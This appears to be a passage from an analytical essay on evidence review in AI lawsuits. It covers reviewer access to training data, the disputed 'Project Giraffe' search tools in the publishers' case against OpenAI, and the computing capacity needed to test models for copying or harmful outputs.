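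Later protocols, such as those for Anthropic's and Midjourney's data, have done more to improve the information reviewers receive than the computers they use. When a protocol sets no minimum computing power, as in Bartz, reviewers can be promised "efficient" searches but given a computer that can't perform them.

The reviewers' success in finding articles is weak evidence that restricted environments would work in an injury suit, where an expert may have to open many files before knowing what to count. Travel, notice periods and short opening hours hinder that kind of exploration most. Fine-tuning sets are easier to review. At two minutes each, one person could read 27,540 examples, the size of Meta's set for Llama 2, in about 115 eight-hour days, and five people could do it in under five weeks.

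### Project Giraffe and the tools OpenAI already had

Judge Wang approved the sandbox after OpenAI said that searching would be slow for everyone. In July 2026 the publishers alleged that this was false. They accuse OpenAI of searching its training data for their articles before and after they sued, as part of an internal effort called Project Giraffe. *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs describe the project as an attempt to identify and block infringing outputs.

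These are one side's allegations, and the most important parts are redacted. The motion opens with a table that compares OpenAI's statements to the court with later testimony from its employee Vincent Monaco, but the testimony is blacked out in the public copy. The New York Times (2026), reporting on its own lawsuit, also noted that the public court documents omit most of his deposition.

According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI began the work in May 2022, before it launched ChatGPT, and built three sets of tools. One searched the training datasets for the plaintiffs' content, another removed personal details from ChatGPT conversations, and a third ran tests on those conversations. The plaintiffs say OpenAI then "pruned" the datasets of Times content, keeping articles that its models were likely to repeat and removing those below a certain threshold.

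The publishers first saw the word "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. By February 2025 they had found the names of Giraffe datasets in the project's documents and source code, and asked OpenAI about them. OpenAI answered that the tool they had identified "did not function in a way that aligned with the request". In March its lawyers wrote that OpenAI had no existing tool that could search for the publishers' intellectual property. OpenAI produced some of the datasets in June 2025, nine months after the hearing. The publishers argue that if OpenAI had handed over its own searches at the start, they would not have needed any of the trips to San Francisco.

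The court's own findings are narrower. Monaco testified for OpenAI in January 2026 on three topics related to the project. Wang (2026) found in *Opinion & Order Re* that he had not prepared properly and that OpenAI's lawyer had impeded the questioning with more than 200 objections. Monaco had spent two to five hours in total preparing for the three topics, had spoken only to lawyers, and answered "don't know" more than 40 times. Wang approved another three and a half hours of testimony, which took place on 8 April and led to the motion. She did not find that OpenAI could have searched its whole training corpus for the publishers' articles.

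Both sides' statements about the tools could be partly true. Web datasets often store each page's address beside its text, so a program can find everything from nytimes.com by reading only the addresses. If a 300-terabyte corpus holds 75 billion pages with 100-byte addresses, the addresses total 7.5 terabytes. At 500 megabytes a second, a program could read them in about four hours, compared with nearly seven days for the full text. OpenAI might therefore have been able to extract Times pages fairly easily while having no efficient way to find copies of Times articles on other websites. The public record doesn't show whether Giraffe worked this way.

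OpenAI could also reasonably object that the publishers wanted to know everything it had trained on, and the pruned dataset leaves out articles that the models were unlikely to repeat. At a hearing, OpenAI called Giraffe an analysis "trying to answer a different question", though it conceded that the two were closely related. Even an incomplete list would have saved reviewers a great deal of work, because they could have started with the articles OpenAI had already found and then searched for the rest.

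OpenAI's statements about chat logs suggest that a lack of tools can be temporary. In May 2025, Monaco declared that OpenAI's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content, and that an engineer would have to design one. By November, OpenAI was asking the court to let it narrow the 20 million logs for relevance before producing them, which would have required a search. The sample was far smaller than the full archive, so the two positions don't directly conflict. But a developer's statement that it has no tool today is a weak reason to fix the reviewers' conditions for a year.

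MLex and Mealey's summarized OpenAI's August 2026 opposition to the motion without explaining what the Giraffe tools could search. When the publishers filed the motion, OpenAI accused the Times of "persisting with their efforts to invade the privacy" of outsiders, in a statement carried by the Free Speech Center. Privacy is a serious reason to protect chat logs, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI could search web pages for newspaper articles.

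The court had apparently not ruled on the motion by early December 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* reported that Judge Wang had asked the two sides to propose a timetable for further briefs by 17 July. OpenAI's own list of developments in the case includes rulings from August and October but no decision on sanctions. This is only modest evidence, since a company might leave a loss off such a list.

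The fourth premise has not yet been proven for OpenAI, but the undisputed facts count against taking a developer's word for it. Developers run many large matching programs on a corpus before training because they have to remove duplicates, filter out unwanted text and keep test questions out of the data. Each program compares a huge collection with a list or with itself. Even without anything like a search engine, a developer might therefore be able to match 20 million articles in one long run.

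A protocol could deal with this by requiring the developer to list, under oath, every tool it has for finding text in the corpus and every search result it holds, and to install those tools for the reviewers. If lawyers directed a particular search, the developer may have a legal reason to withhold the results, as OpenAI claimed for some Giraffe material, but it could still provide the program. The New York terms for source code already include a similar requirement, that the review computer be comparable to those the developer's staff use.

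The same rule would help in an injury suit. Developers often run programs that score text for violence, sexual content or self-harm. If those scores still exist, a family's expert could use them to sort the corpus and read the worst passages first. Without access to the scores, she would have to sift through her own search results while the developer had a ranked list.

### Models

When reviewers test a model, they are limited by how many prompts they can send and how much of the model's computation they can see. Reading time is not the problem, because nobody reads model weights.

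The security arguments for a restricted environment are strongest for model weights, and isolation hinders reviewers less than it does with a training corpus. An expert who sends prompts to a secure server gets the same information as one who runs her own copy, as long as the server has the right version, precision and settings, and she doesn't need to browse files as she would with a corpus. If the developer provides enough capacity and the right kind of access, a restricted environment can therefore be fully adequate for a model, which is hard to achieve for a corpus.

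Copyright plaintiffs need a lot of capacity. The 32-accelerator cluster described earlier could answer 2.5 million prompts in a week, the length of the free inspection that the news publishers received. It would need 30 days to answer one prompt for each of 10.8 million works. A $15,000 budget at GPT-4's list price would have covered about 3% of the works. Neither limit would stop a publisher from proving that a model sometimes copies, but either would prevent a thorough test of every work.

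Access to a model's token probabilities can replace millions of repeated prompts. A developer that refuses this access on security grounds should have to allow many more prompts, because otherwise reviewers can't tell a passage the model will never repeat from one it repeats once in a million attempts.

In an injury suit, the computing capacity an expert needs depends on the size of the effect being tested for, so a time limit that is long enough for one family's suit could be too short for another's. If one version of a chatbot encourages self-harm in 40% of replies to a message and another never does, 100 replies from each will make the difference obvious. Telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 replies from each version, at the usual 95% confidence level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four versions at ten points in a conversation would then take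 92,000 replies, or about six hours on the cluster. Testing them at 300 points would take nearly eight days, slightly more than the newspapers' free week.

Developers may also have much better evidence about their models than reviewers can produce in a week. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI ran its own tests for copied text in 2023 and 2024, but the results are redacted. In January 2026, Monaco could not estimate how many times OpenAI had evaluated its filter. The publishers later asked for any tests OpenAI had run since they sued. The court denied the request but left them free to ask again.

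Existing results are particularly valuable for retired models. If the developer no longer has the weights, the software or the old filters, no amount of computing power can recreate the product people used, and the developer's records may contain the only measurements of it.
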